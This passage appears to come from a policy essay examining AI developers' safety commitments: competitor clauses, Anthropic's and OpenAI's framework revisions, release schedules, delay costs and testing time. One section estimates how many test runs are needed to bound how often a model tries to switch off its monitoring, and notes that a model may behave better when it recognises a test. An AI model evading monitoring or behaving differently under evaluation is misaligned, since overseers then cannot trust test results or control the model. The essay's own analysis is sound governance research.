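A competitor clause takes effect only after one developer moves first, and that developer is likely to be one that has underestimated the risk. Suppose five companies each have a model with a true risk of 10 per cent, and all five have promised not to release above 5 per cent. They are honest and competent, but their risk estimates vary around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

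A company releases wrongly if its estimate is 5 per cent or lower, at least one standard deviation below the true risk of 10 per cent. For a single company the chance of this is about 16 per cent. The chance that all five get it right is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases wrongly is about 58 per cent. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 4 per cent. No company in this example is biased or reckless, but whether any of them releases depends on the most optimistic estimate.

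The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises whenever any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one person's error determines the outcome. With ten companies in the example, the chance of a wrong release is 82 per cent.

The 58 per cent figure holds only if the companies' errors are independent. Real developers read the same research and use some of the same tests. If the correlation between their estimates were 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five released wrongly would fall to about 41 per cent, still far above 16 per cent. Commercial pressure would raise that chance again by lowering every company's estimate.

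Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others would decide. In the example, if a release needed at least three of the five companies to judge the risk acceptable, the chance of a wrong release would drop to about 3 per cent. But about 13 per cent of the time, the rule would also block a model with a true risk of only 2 per cent. Competitors do not vote on each other's launches, but a company that is about to go first can still ask why the others have not launched. Its own low estimate is probably wrong if they have similar models and have judged them too dangerous, but if they are just slower, the fact that they have not launched is little evidence of danger.

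After the first release, a clause may let the other four companies follow. Their estimates are higher, averaging more than 11 per cent, so most of them rightly believe that their models exceed the limit. To release without a clause, they would have to break or revise their promise, but a clause lets them argue that the damage has already been done. If each release adds to the danger and three of them follow, the total risk rises from 10 per cent to 34 per cent. One company's misjudgement has then led others to release models above the limit, even though most of the companies read their own evidence correctly.

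OpenAI's conditions would slow this down. It would have to confirm that the first model was dangerous and badly protected, then show that following suit would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It couldn't honestly show this if each new model added to the danger. Under Anthropic's current policy, Anthropic would not need an exception if the first mover's release showed that Anthropic had lost its lead. It would have to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, with board approval if the comparison mattered enough.

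The example assumes that each company cares only about its limit. *Racing to the Precipice*, another 2016 paper, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models what happens when companies also want to win. Several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has some level of ability and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The team that is fastest after this sacrifice wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

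How much safety the winner chooses depends on how badly the teams want to beat each other. In the most extreme case, every team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. A trailing team that can see the others' abilities will then give up all its safety to catch up, and the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. Anthropic's policy is similar in that its duty to delay when ahead lasts only while it believes its lead is significant. Having more teams generally makes the race more dangerous too.

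The paper's more surprising finding is that the danger can increase when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because they can see when cutting a little safety would win the race. This complicates efforts to give developers better evidence about each other. Anthropic needs such evidence before its duty to delay applies, but the same evidence might show that its lead is small. Evidence about rivals' safeguards may be more helpful than evidence about their speed, because it can assure a careful company that it will not be the only one to slow down.

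The model has one winner and one possible disaster, whereas AI companies sell competing products side by side and can recover from a late launch. It also has no customers, courts or regulators to punish carelessness. It is therefore better evidence about which conditions make a race worse than about how dangerous the present one is.

### The dispute over Anthropic's change

Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons when it announced the new policy. Tests had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments that a threshold had been crossed. The political climate had turned against regulation. The safeguards that the old policy implied for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to withstand the most capable states was "currently not possible" and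 would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

These reasons rest on the argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe. The careful company would fall behind and lose its influence and its ability to study advanced models, while developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Whether this is right depends partly on the kind of danger. If attackers choose the least protected model for misuse, a careful company adds little risk by staying in the race, so even a small benefit could justify staying.

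For dangers that add up, the argument needs a lot more support. Suppose three companies have independent risks, 3 per cent for a careful one and 5 per cent for each of the other two. The total risk is about 12.5 per cent, and it falls to 9.75 per cent if the careful company stops. To offset the risk it adds by staying, the careful company would have to bring each rival's risk down to about 3.5 per cent, through safety research that they adopt, standards that they copy or laws that it helps to pass. If its presence makes the others hurry, it would also have to offset the risk that causes.

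Anthropic has some evidence that it influences other companies. Some have followed it in publishing frameworks and have added filters against biological weapons like its own. But nobody has measured how much these steps reduced the risk. Anthropic's influence could now also lead others to weaken their safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that companies which copied the original policy will use the rewrite as an excuse to loosen their own commitments, without copying the new reports that came with it.

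The length of the pause also matters. A company that stopped for years, waiting for security that nobody knows how to build, could well drop out of the race, but one that stopped for two months probably wouldn't. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in 2026 and remained among the leading developers. Anthropic's argument justifies dropping an open-ended promise to pause, but not refusing to promise any pause. For instance, it could have committed to a fixed delay whenever it found an unacceptable risk. Williams and Freund make a related complaint that Anthropic could have taken on more unconditional duties without giving up much, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of ability.

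Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change but grew more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the old exception, which would reward it for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

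They still thought the change had a drawback, because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing such a model would have damaged the company's reputation and might have brought in regulators. A pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning to everyone else. A long report concluding that the risk is too high but the company is going ahead anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. They add that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, only regulation can solve the problem, so the company should push for it harder than it has.

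A harsher criticism is that advance commitments are meant to bind companies precisely when keeping them looks unwise. Commenting on the August report, thezvi predicts that companies will rationalise as they rush towards a release, and wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count. The blogger accepts that rules must sometimes be relaxed, since a company that could never relax a rule would never write a strict one, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a release is pending, and that companies should be willing to make real sacrifices.

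Anthropic can answer part of this. It says that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it was not loosening the rules for a model that had just crossed a threshold. It was also open about what it was giving up. That counts in its favour, because a company that wanted to avoid its promise quietly could have left the wording in place and interpreted every ambiguous test result as below the threshold.

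However, the new policy does not remove the incentive that Williams and Freund saw in the old exception. Anthropic can still avoid a difficult conversation with its board by finding that the industry's risk is not high, or that rivals played only a small part in its decision. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is limited. If a Risk Report did so, named the competitors' models used for comparison, and explained whether Anthropic's model adds to the total danger or only shifts it from one model to another, that would be strong evidence that Anthropic was keeping its risk estimate separate from its reasons for going ahead.

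## Check the revisions: telling learning from gradual loosening

The shuttle's booster joint violated a written NASA rule, so headquarters had to sign a waiver before flights could continue. An AI developer writes its own rules, so it can change one instead of seeking a waiver. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, and OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. Several of these revisions reduced the company's duties. In each case, the company may have learned that a rule was useless, or it may have grown used to a danger.

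### A proposed test

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are prone to drift however capable their models become. In their view, safety procedures don't prevent this, because the drift happens through the procedures themselves. A company can carry out every test and review its rules require while those rules get weaker. Their evidence comes from *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose operators had got used to handling small faults informally. They chose these disasters because they are well documented, and accept that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

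They think AI companies are more exposed to this danger than NASA was, because AI has no mature safety standard, so industry practice becomes the standard by default. But they concede that AI companies know far more about the danger than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and that a history of revisions is as consistent with learning as with normalization.

Barkett and colleagues propose telling learning from gradual loosening by looking at what a company's revisions follow and which way they go. If the company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen its capability thresholds. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, make the rules more permissive, and further entrench provisions about rivals. Barkett and colleagues have not run this test themselves.

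This check is a good idea but hard to apply. A revision's timing and direction can suggest different explanations, since a company may loosen a rule after learning that it was pointless, or tighten one because a rival did. "Qualifying" a threshold can also mean weakening it. And competitive events are so common in AI that most revisions will come soon after one, even by chance. If rivals make a notable move every three weeks on average, at random times, the chance of at least one in the 30 days before a given revision is about 76 per cent.

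### Anthropic from version 2.0 to 3.4

Anthropic records its revisions, usually with reasons, in a changelog at the end of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would automatically have triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024, version 2.0 made this threshold a "checkpoint", which triggers only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had set the threshold while still working out the threats, and now believed that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards. It cites no test result for this change in the changelog. The change loosened a requirement, but version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that significantly speed up AI research.

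Version 2.0 also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. This was stricter in that it put the burden of proof on the company, but the board no longer approved the tests in advance, so the company had more freedom to choose its evidence. Anthropic dropped a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold because it thought the science of testing could not yet support such a precise figure. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations, allowed different safeguards for trusted users, and removed two kinds of attack from its basic security standard, reasoning that the models concerned were not yet dangerous.

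Version 2.0 widened the competitor clause, as Williams and Freund found. This change matters most for the test, but Anthropic left it out of the changelog's list of the version's most notable changes.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below. Anthropic said that the promise added needless complexity, because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That reason is plausible, but the change allows the company to design a test after seeing what its model can do, which the old promise had prevented. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the next level of safeguards,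 so under the old promise the tests for the level above that would have been due at about that time.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before that release. The stronger security standard had previously excluded from its scope only the most sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons misuse came much more from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards than from theft by a few employees.

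Neither of these 2025 changes followed a known safety finding, and Anthropic did not mention a rival in explaining them. Both came just before the rule would have started to burden the company. The proposed test has no category for this, although a company's own launch date creates as much pressure as a competitor's. NASA, for example, signed its waiver a week before a flight. An innocent explanation is that people read a rule most closely when they first have to comply with it. But Anthropic's argument about insiders did not depend on anything discovered in 2025, and the company could have made it when it wrote the standard, so the timing is suspicious, though the argument may still be right.

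The February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the commitment to pause, is the only revision that Anthropic justified by competition. It also expanded a footnote about rivals into a set of written commitments. This looks like the entrenchment that Barkett and colleagues predict, although some of those commitments add duties. No single event explains the date, since the push for the rewrite had begun inside the company about a year earlier. The same version introduced Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

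Four smaller revisions followed within five months. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to call for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This change clearly tightened the policy, though the review may be private. Anthropic gave no reason for the change in the changelog.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold for novel weapons at a model that could significantly help a team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Under Version 3.3, a weapon comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model has to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom the team would otherwise have needed to recruit. The first change makes the threshold easier to cross and the second makes it harder, so whether it became stricter overall depends on which weapons and which kinds of help are likely.

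Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research twice, in versions 3.1 and 3.4. The threshold was originally met if a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, it is met if a model could replace the company's researchers or if the overall pace of AI progress has doubled.

Suppose other sources of progress dry up, so that research without AI would run at half its old pace, and AI triples that reduced pace. Research then runs three times as fast as it would without AI, but only 1.5 times as fast as before. On one reading of the original wording, a model that triples the speed of research has crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4 it has not, unless it could also replace the researchers. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has been difficult to define. Five weeks later, the company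 disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic was open about the new definition, which has its own section in the company's *Risk Report* (2026).

Version 3.4 also lets Anthropic share the full Risk Report with as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the material and its own growth. A report may now describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier, which Anthropic said would make thorough reports easier to write. In return, the company must disclose any redactions, as it already did.

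### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, graded the framework's provisions by how binding they are, from allowing an action to encouraging, requesting or demanding it. They found that OpenAI requests tests for only a small minority of the risks in a standard catalogue and demands tests for none, and that the chief executive can override the safety advisers.

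This is a useful reading of one version, but the paper does not grade the 2023 version, so it can't show that the rules became weaker. It also argues that the framework demands nothing because it is only a PDF file, but by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything, however strict. The paper infers from the deletion of the "Medium" rating that OpenAI encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities. As the paper points out, OpenAI had already released o1, which was rated Medium, under the old version, so this finding should not be mistaken for a trend. The paper also describes the chief executive as a leader of the board's safety committee, which had stopped being true a year earlier.

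The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds that some changes tightened the framework and others loosened it. The new version covers the danger that a misaligned model poses while only OpenAI's staff are using it, which the old one dealt with in a single sentence. OpenAI also no longer tests safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model, a method that shows only that the safeguards work when nobody tries to get round them. But OpenAI had promised independent third-party audits of its results, and now offers outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it. The commentary calls the new commitment weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the old one.

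The change log in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) mentions neither the audit promise nor its removal. It describes the new competitor clause as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk". OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of research topics because it could not study them properly without classified information. It also moved self-replication there because it thought its account of the threat was not yet mature enough. Anthropic had downgraded self-replication six months earlier. The two companies may have reached the same view of the evidence, or OpenAI may have found it easier to relax once Anthropic had.

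OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, which quotes the old Critical threshold of a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* again listed "harmful manipulation" as a risk.

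### The count

This table sorts the main changes by whether they loosened or tightened a duty.

| Revision | Loosened | Tightened | Mixed or neutral | Around that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, Oct 2024 | 5: self-replication threshold, evaluation interval, safety buffer, basic security, trusted users | 2: AI research threshold, written reports with outside input | 1: fixed tests replaced by an argument | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later |
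| Anthropic 2.1, Mar 2025 | 1: next level's tests | 1: state weapons threshold | 0 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | 1: insiders | 0 | 0 | Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| Anthropic 3.0, Feb 2026 | 1: commitment to pause | 1: Risk Reports and roadmap | 0 | First Risk Report the same month |
| Anthropic 3.1 and 3.2, Apr 2026 | 0 | 1: trust's power over outside review | 1: automated research threshold | Tip about contractors the same month |
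| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1: novel weapons threshold | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* two days later |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | 3: automated research threshold, staff access, reporting date | 1: disclosure of redactions | 0 | Stronger unreleased model disclosed five weeks later |
| **Anthropic, total** | **11** | **6** | **3** | |
| OpenAI 2, Apr 2025 | 6: persuasion, nuclear weapons, self-replication, outside audits, safety drills, competitor clause | 3: misalignment in internal use, tests of safeguards, written reports | 1: Low and Medium ratings | OpenAI's o3 the next day |

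Anthropic loosened its commitments more often than it tightened them, but not by enough to rule out chance. Of the 17 clear changes, 11 were loosenings. If loosening and tightening were equally likely, a count at least that high would occur about 17 per cent of the time. Counting the three mixed changes as loosenings lowers this to 6 per cent, and counting them as tightenings raises it to 41 per cent. All three figures are too low, because changes made in the same revision are not independent. The count also gives a 30-day shift in a reporting date the same weight as the end of the commitment to pause.

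Four of Anthropic's six tightenings concern reporting and review, while nine of its 11 loosenings concern what the company must test for, how it must protect a model or when it must stop. Anthropic now has more duties to explain itself but fewer to take specific safety measures. Someone who thinks public scrutiny restrains companies better than fixed rules could call this an improvement, but more now depends on the company's own judgement.

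An honest company would probably also loosen its rules more often than it tightened them. Suppose it writes 20 rules with little experience, and ten turn out too strict and ten too lenient. It finds eight of the strict ones, because they get in people's way every week, but only three of the lenient ones, because those cause no trouble until something goes wrong. It loosens the eight and tightens the three. Every correction is right, but two of the remaining rules are too strict and seven are too lenient. Learning from the problems that are easiest to notice can therefore produce much the same result as normalization, even without pressure from rivals.

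Outsiders see competitive events immediately but may learn of safety problems late or never, which biases the test towards finding normalization. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing Anthropic's August report, says the company received an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic gave the trust its new powers that same month. There is no evidence that the tip was the reason, but someone coding the revisions from public news in May would not have known about it.

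The companies chose the reasons in their changelogs, and those reasons are consistently flattering. In its changelog, Anthropic never writes that a rule was too expensive or that a team missed a deadline. Counting every deleted goal as a loosening can mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company removed a goal on finding weaknesses in its weapons filters because it had met the goal early.

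Some tightening follows neither of the two triggers and never appears in a changelog. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time, and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei hopes to formalise the company's recent voluntary steps over time (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), but until then the company can drop them without revising any rule.

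### What would settle it

A fair coder would start with a scoring guide written in advance and a second coder who did not know the dates or the companies. They would also need drafts and internal messages showing when someone first proposed each change and why. Most importantly, they would need to know whether the old rule would have made a difference. For each loosened threshold, the company could apply the old wording to its newest model and publish the result. If the model is below both the old and new thresholds, the change has had no effect so far. If it crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the company owes a much better explanation than calling the change a "clarification".

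Evidence of normalization would be a series of duties loosened shortly before they took effect, without relying on a new finding, and at least one model that was not given stronger safeguards as a result. Anthropic's two changes of spring 2025 meet the first condition and largely meet the second, but nobody has shown that either change kept a model from being given stronger safeguards. Evidence of learning would be a dated safety finding before each change, and rules that tightened after bad news as readily as they loosened after good news.

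Anthropic admitted in August that its February report had not covered the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers, and it raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low. If Anthropic now requires future reports to cover those platforms, that would be a clear case of learning.

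## Check the calendar: whether release schedules leave time for an unwelcome result

A bad safety result can change a release only if the company still has time to act on it. At the invented company with the 200-question test, a laboratory study would have taken ten weeks, and the launch was three weeks away. Outsiders rarely see a launch plan, but they can see how often a company releases models and what a delay would cost it. Sometimes they can find out how long the testers had.

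### How often new models arrive

The table shows the main releases of three developers from mid-2025 to February 2026.

| Developer | Releases | Days between them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sept), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov), Opus 4.6 (5 Feb 2026) | 75, 55, 56, 73 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec), GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb 2026) | 97, 29, 56 | 61 |
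| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stable version (17 June 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb 2026) | 154, 93 | 124 |

The averages depend on which models count as main releases. If only the Opus models count, Anthropic's average rises to 86 days. But the company did not slow down later in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and a model called Fable. Anthropic therefore released at least four models in the 265 days after Opus 4.6, which is one every 66 days or less on average.

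Launches also cluster. All three companies released a leading model within two weeks in November 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI both did so on 5 February 2026. Some of this may be chance, but it is what we would expect if companies consider each other's launches when choosing their own dates. A date chosen that way isn't tied to when the safety tests will be finished.

The interval between releases is a better guide to how quickly a delayed model becomes outdated than to how much time is available for testing, because a company works on several models at once. If a company replaces its best model every 65 days, a 30-day delay uses up almost half the time in which the new model would have been its best.

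### What a delay costs

Anthropic published detailed accounts in 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter, up 47 per cent from the second. Delaying a new model by six weeks could reduce that growth, though customers would keep paying for the existing models. If growth stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the same rate, revenue at any later date would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay, or $2.7 billion lower in a quarter like the third. The real cost would probably be smaller, since some growth comes from customers still adopting older models, but it could be larger if a rival used the six weeks to win customers for good.

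Some customers switch quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Little more than two weeks later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Astra had about 13 per cent of the business spending on AI tracked by the expenses company Ramp, compared with 8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. These figures probably exaggerate the threat, because Ramp's cover only one model from each company and OpenRouter attracts the customers who find switching easiest. Some investors told reporters that large companies are slow to change suppliers.

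Three unnamed sources in the same article said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter Astra. A week earlier, Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down. One source said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of its deliberations. So a rival's launch affected when Anthropic considered releasing the model, but nothing in the article suggests that anyone shortened a test.

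Anthropic would also have to keep paying its bills during a delay. By November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of this is conditional or can be terminated, and that some payments run to 2045. If the remaining $681.6 billion were spread evenly over 19 years, Anthropic would owe about $98 million a day. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others.

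Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before every launch to find out whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. At $98 million a day, Anthropic's firm commitments would cost about $9 billion over 90 days. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and its existing products would still bring in money. On these rough figures, Anthropic passes the test easily. A delay would hurt its growth and perhaps its share price, but the company can't plausibly claim it must release a model to survive. A smaller developer with the same kind of contracts and less cash might fail the test.

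### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opened its share sale in October, states on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. As Sharma notes, the filing also warns that safety assessments may lead the company to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company told investors that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect revenue growth. As an example, it said it had put off pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, for more than a month to protect a new model better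 against theft.

Companies include warnings like these partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. They still make a delay somewhat easier, because an investor who bought shares after reading that safety work might slow growth has a poor basis for complaining when it does.

The filing also contains the opposite warning. Mills reports that Anthropic ties its success to having the best models and accepts that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. This plainly describes the calendar problem, though this warning too may have been included for legal reasons.

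Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and concluded from it that the company would not slow down alone. A month later Anthropic postponed its next model, though no rival had promised to do the same, and its shares rose. The rise counts against the idea that the stock market punishes every delay, although one day's trading doesn't show that investors will always accept delays. OpenAI has no comparable filing because its chief executive, Sam Altman, decided against a listing in 2026, saying that concerns about AI safety made it a bad time.

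### How long the testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models from months to days. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one told the newspaper that testers discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That spring METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, had three weeks with early versions of OpenAI's o3 and called this a relatively short time.

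These reports are now well over a year old and concern one company. Anthropic's policy documents contain several more recent admissions about time. Anthropic explains in its current policy that it publishes a roadmap of safety goals partly because such work is otherwise hard to prioritise and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". When it changed the rules for Risk Reports in July 2026, it wrote that it wanted to stop having to add very recent developments "on short notice", and that it aims to hold Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards. That is sensible for a document meant to stay valid for months, but the less thorough system card is the one the public gets on the day a model is released.

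Anthropic's executives approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Within a week of that, Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers and asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments may arrive 37 days after the board and the trust receive the report, which is more than half the average interval between Anthropic's releases. Anthropic usually seeks some outside feedback earlier, and says it will try to have the full review finished before the board and the trust consider the report. Until it manages this, a reviewer who finds a serious mistake will often report it after the company has made its decision.

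These reviews may soon matter more. Anthropic must arrange one whenever the trust asks, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated research. Rijo found that Anthropic added a warning to its November filing that it may "imminently meet" one of that threshold's two definitions.

### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose a company wants to be 95 per cent confident that its model tries to switch off its monitoring in fewer than one run in 1,000. It needs about 3,000 runs without a single attempt. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no attempts in *n* runs would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3,000. More generally, after *n* runs without an attempt, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by *n*.

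If the launch date leaves time for only 500 runs, the upper limit is six in 1,000. The company could truthfully report in both cases that it saw no attempts, so a reader of a system card should look for the number of runs. Even after 3,000 clean runs, a model that does a million tasks a day could still make up to 1,000 attempts a day. The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better because it recognises a test.

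Now suppose one of the 3,000 runs contains an attempt. The company could keep testing the same model, but it would need about 1,740 more runs without an attempt, or about 4,740 in total, to get back to the limit of one in 1,000. It should have written down this option in advance, because extending a test only when the result is bad follows the uneven stopping rule of the saliva experiment. If it retrains the model instead, it has to start again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different model.

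The next table gives invented but plausible times for the second course. Each run takes two hours and the company can do 50 at once, so 3,000 runs take five days. The last column shows the times if the tests ran ten times faster.

| Step | Days | Days with faster tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 runs | 5 | 0.5 |
| Other safety tests | 10 | 1 |
| Investigating the odd result | 10 | 10 |
| Retraining | 14 | 14 |
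| Repeating the 3,000 runs | 5 | 0.5 |
| Repeating the other tests | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | **54** | **27** |

The other tests have to be repeated because training away one fault can cause another. The whole process takes 54 days, which just fits into Anthropic's average interval of 65 if testing starts almost as soon as the previous model is out. If the first repair fails, a second round of investigation, retraining and testing adds 39 days, for a total of 93. Fourteen days might be enough to adjust a finished model, but a fault that comes from pre-training could take as long to remove as a frontier model takes to train, which is weeks or months according to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by EconoTimes.

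A company should expect some odd results even from a good model. If the model tries to switch off its monitoring only once in 10,000 runs, ten times less often than the limit, there is a 26 per cent chance of seeing at least one attempt in 3,000 runs. If the company tests for ten such behaviours separately, it will see at least one odd result in 95 per cent of releases. A launch plan that allows 15 days for testing and no time for investigation therefore works only if staff can dismiss most odd results quickly. Because they will often be right to do so, dismissing them can become a habit.

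### Deeper tests, less often

Anthropic's best defence is that testing often can leave less time for testing well. Its 2023 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model, such as further training. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with more efficient methods. It had found that the three-month cycle forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

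This is believable, and it fits the example above, in which one bad result takes most of two months to resolve. With the same staff, a six-month cycle allows twice as much work on each assessment. But if faults appear at random times, the average delay before the next assessment rises from six weeks to three months. Anthropic treated the size of the testing team and the pace of development as fixed, but it could have kept the three-month cycle and hired more testers or released models less often.

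The February 2026 rewrite went further by separating the main risk assessment, the Risk Report, from releases. At one release every 65 days, one to three models could come out in the three to six months between reports. The report's writers are under less pressure to reach a convenient conclusion because they don't have to finish in time for a launch. The disadvantage is that a launch no longer has to wait for the report.

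Anthropic's policy names no test result that would hold a release until someone has explained it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that "there is no pre-deployment gate mechanism here", which is a little too strong but right about the part that matters most here. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant decisions about releasing a model, based on the company's risk assessments. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must also publish an analysis of that model. The schedule gives the staff who write the Risk Report time to find bad news, but doesn't ensure that the people planning the launch will wait for it.

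For models that only Anthropic's staff use, the delay can be longer. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. By then the model may have been writing code and helping to train its successors for a month or more. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. In the worked example, 14 days would not be enough to finish the first round of tests. With the faster tests, it would be enough to find and investigate an odd result, but not to repair the model. The wait will be much more useful if Anthropic extends it when a result is unresolved.

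### Smaller steps and faster tests

Frequent releases may be safer in one respect, because each new model differs less from the last. If something goes wrong, engineers have fewer changes to search through, and they can go back to a recent model that works almost as well. A missed launch also matters less when the next one is two months away, because the company can drop the faulty model and put its improvements into the following one. These ways of responding to an unwelcome result are the strongest part of the case for a fast schedule. A company that claims these benefits could support the claim by naming models it has dropped.

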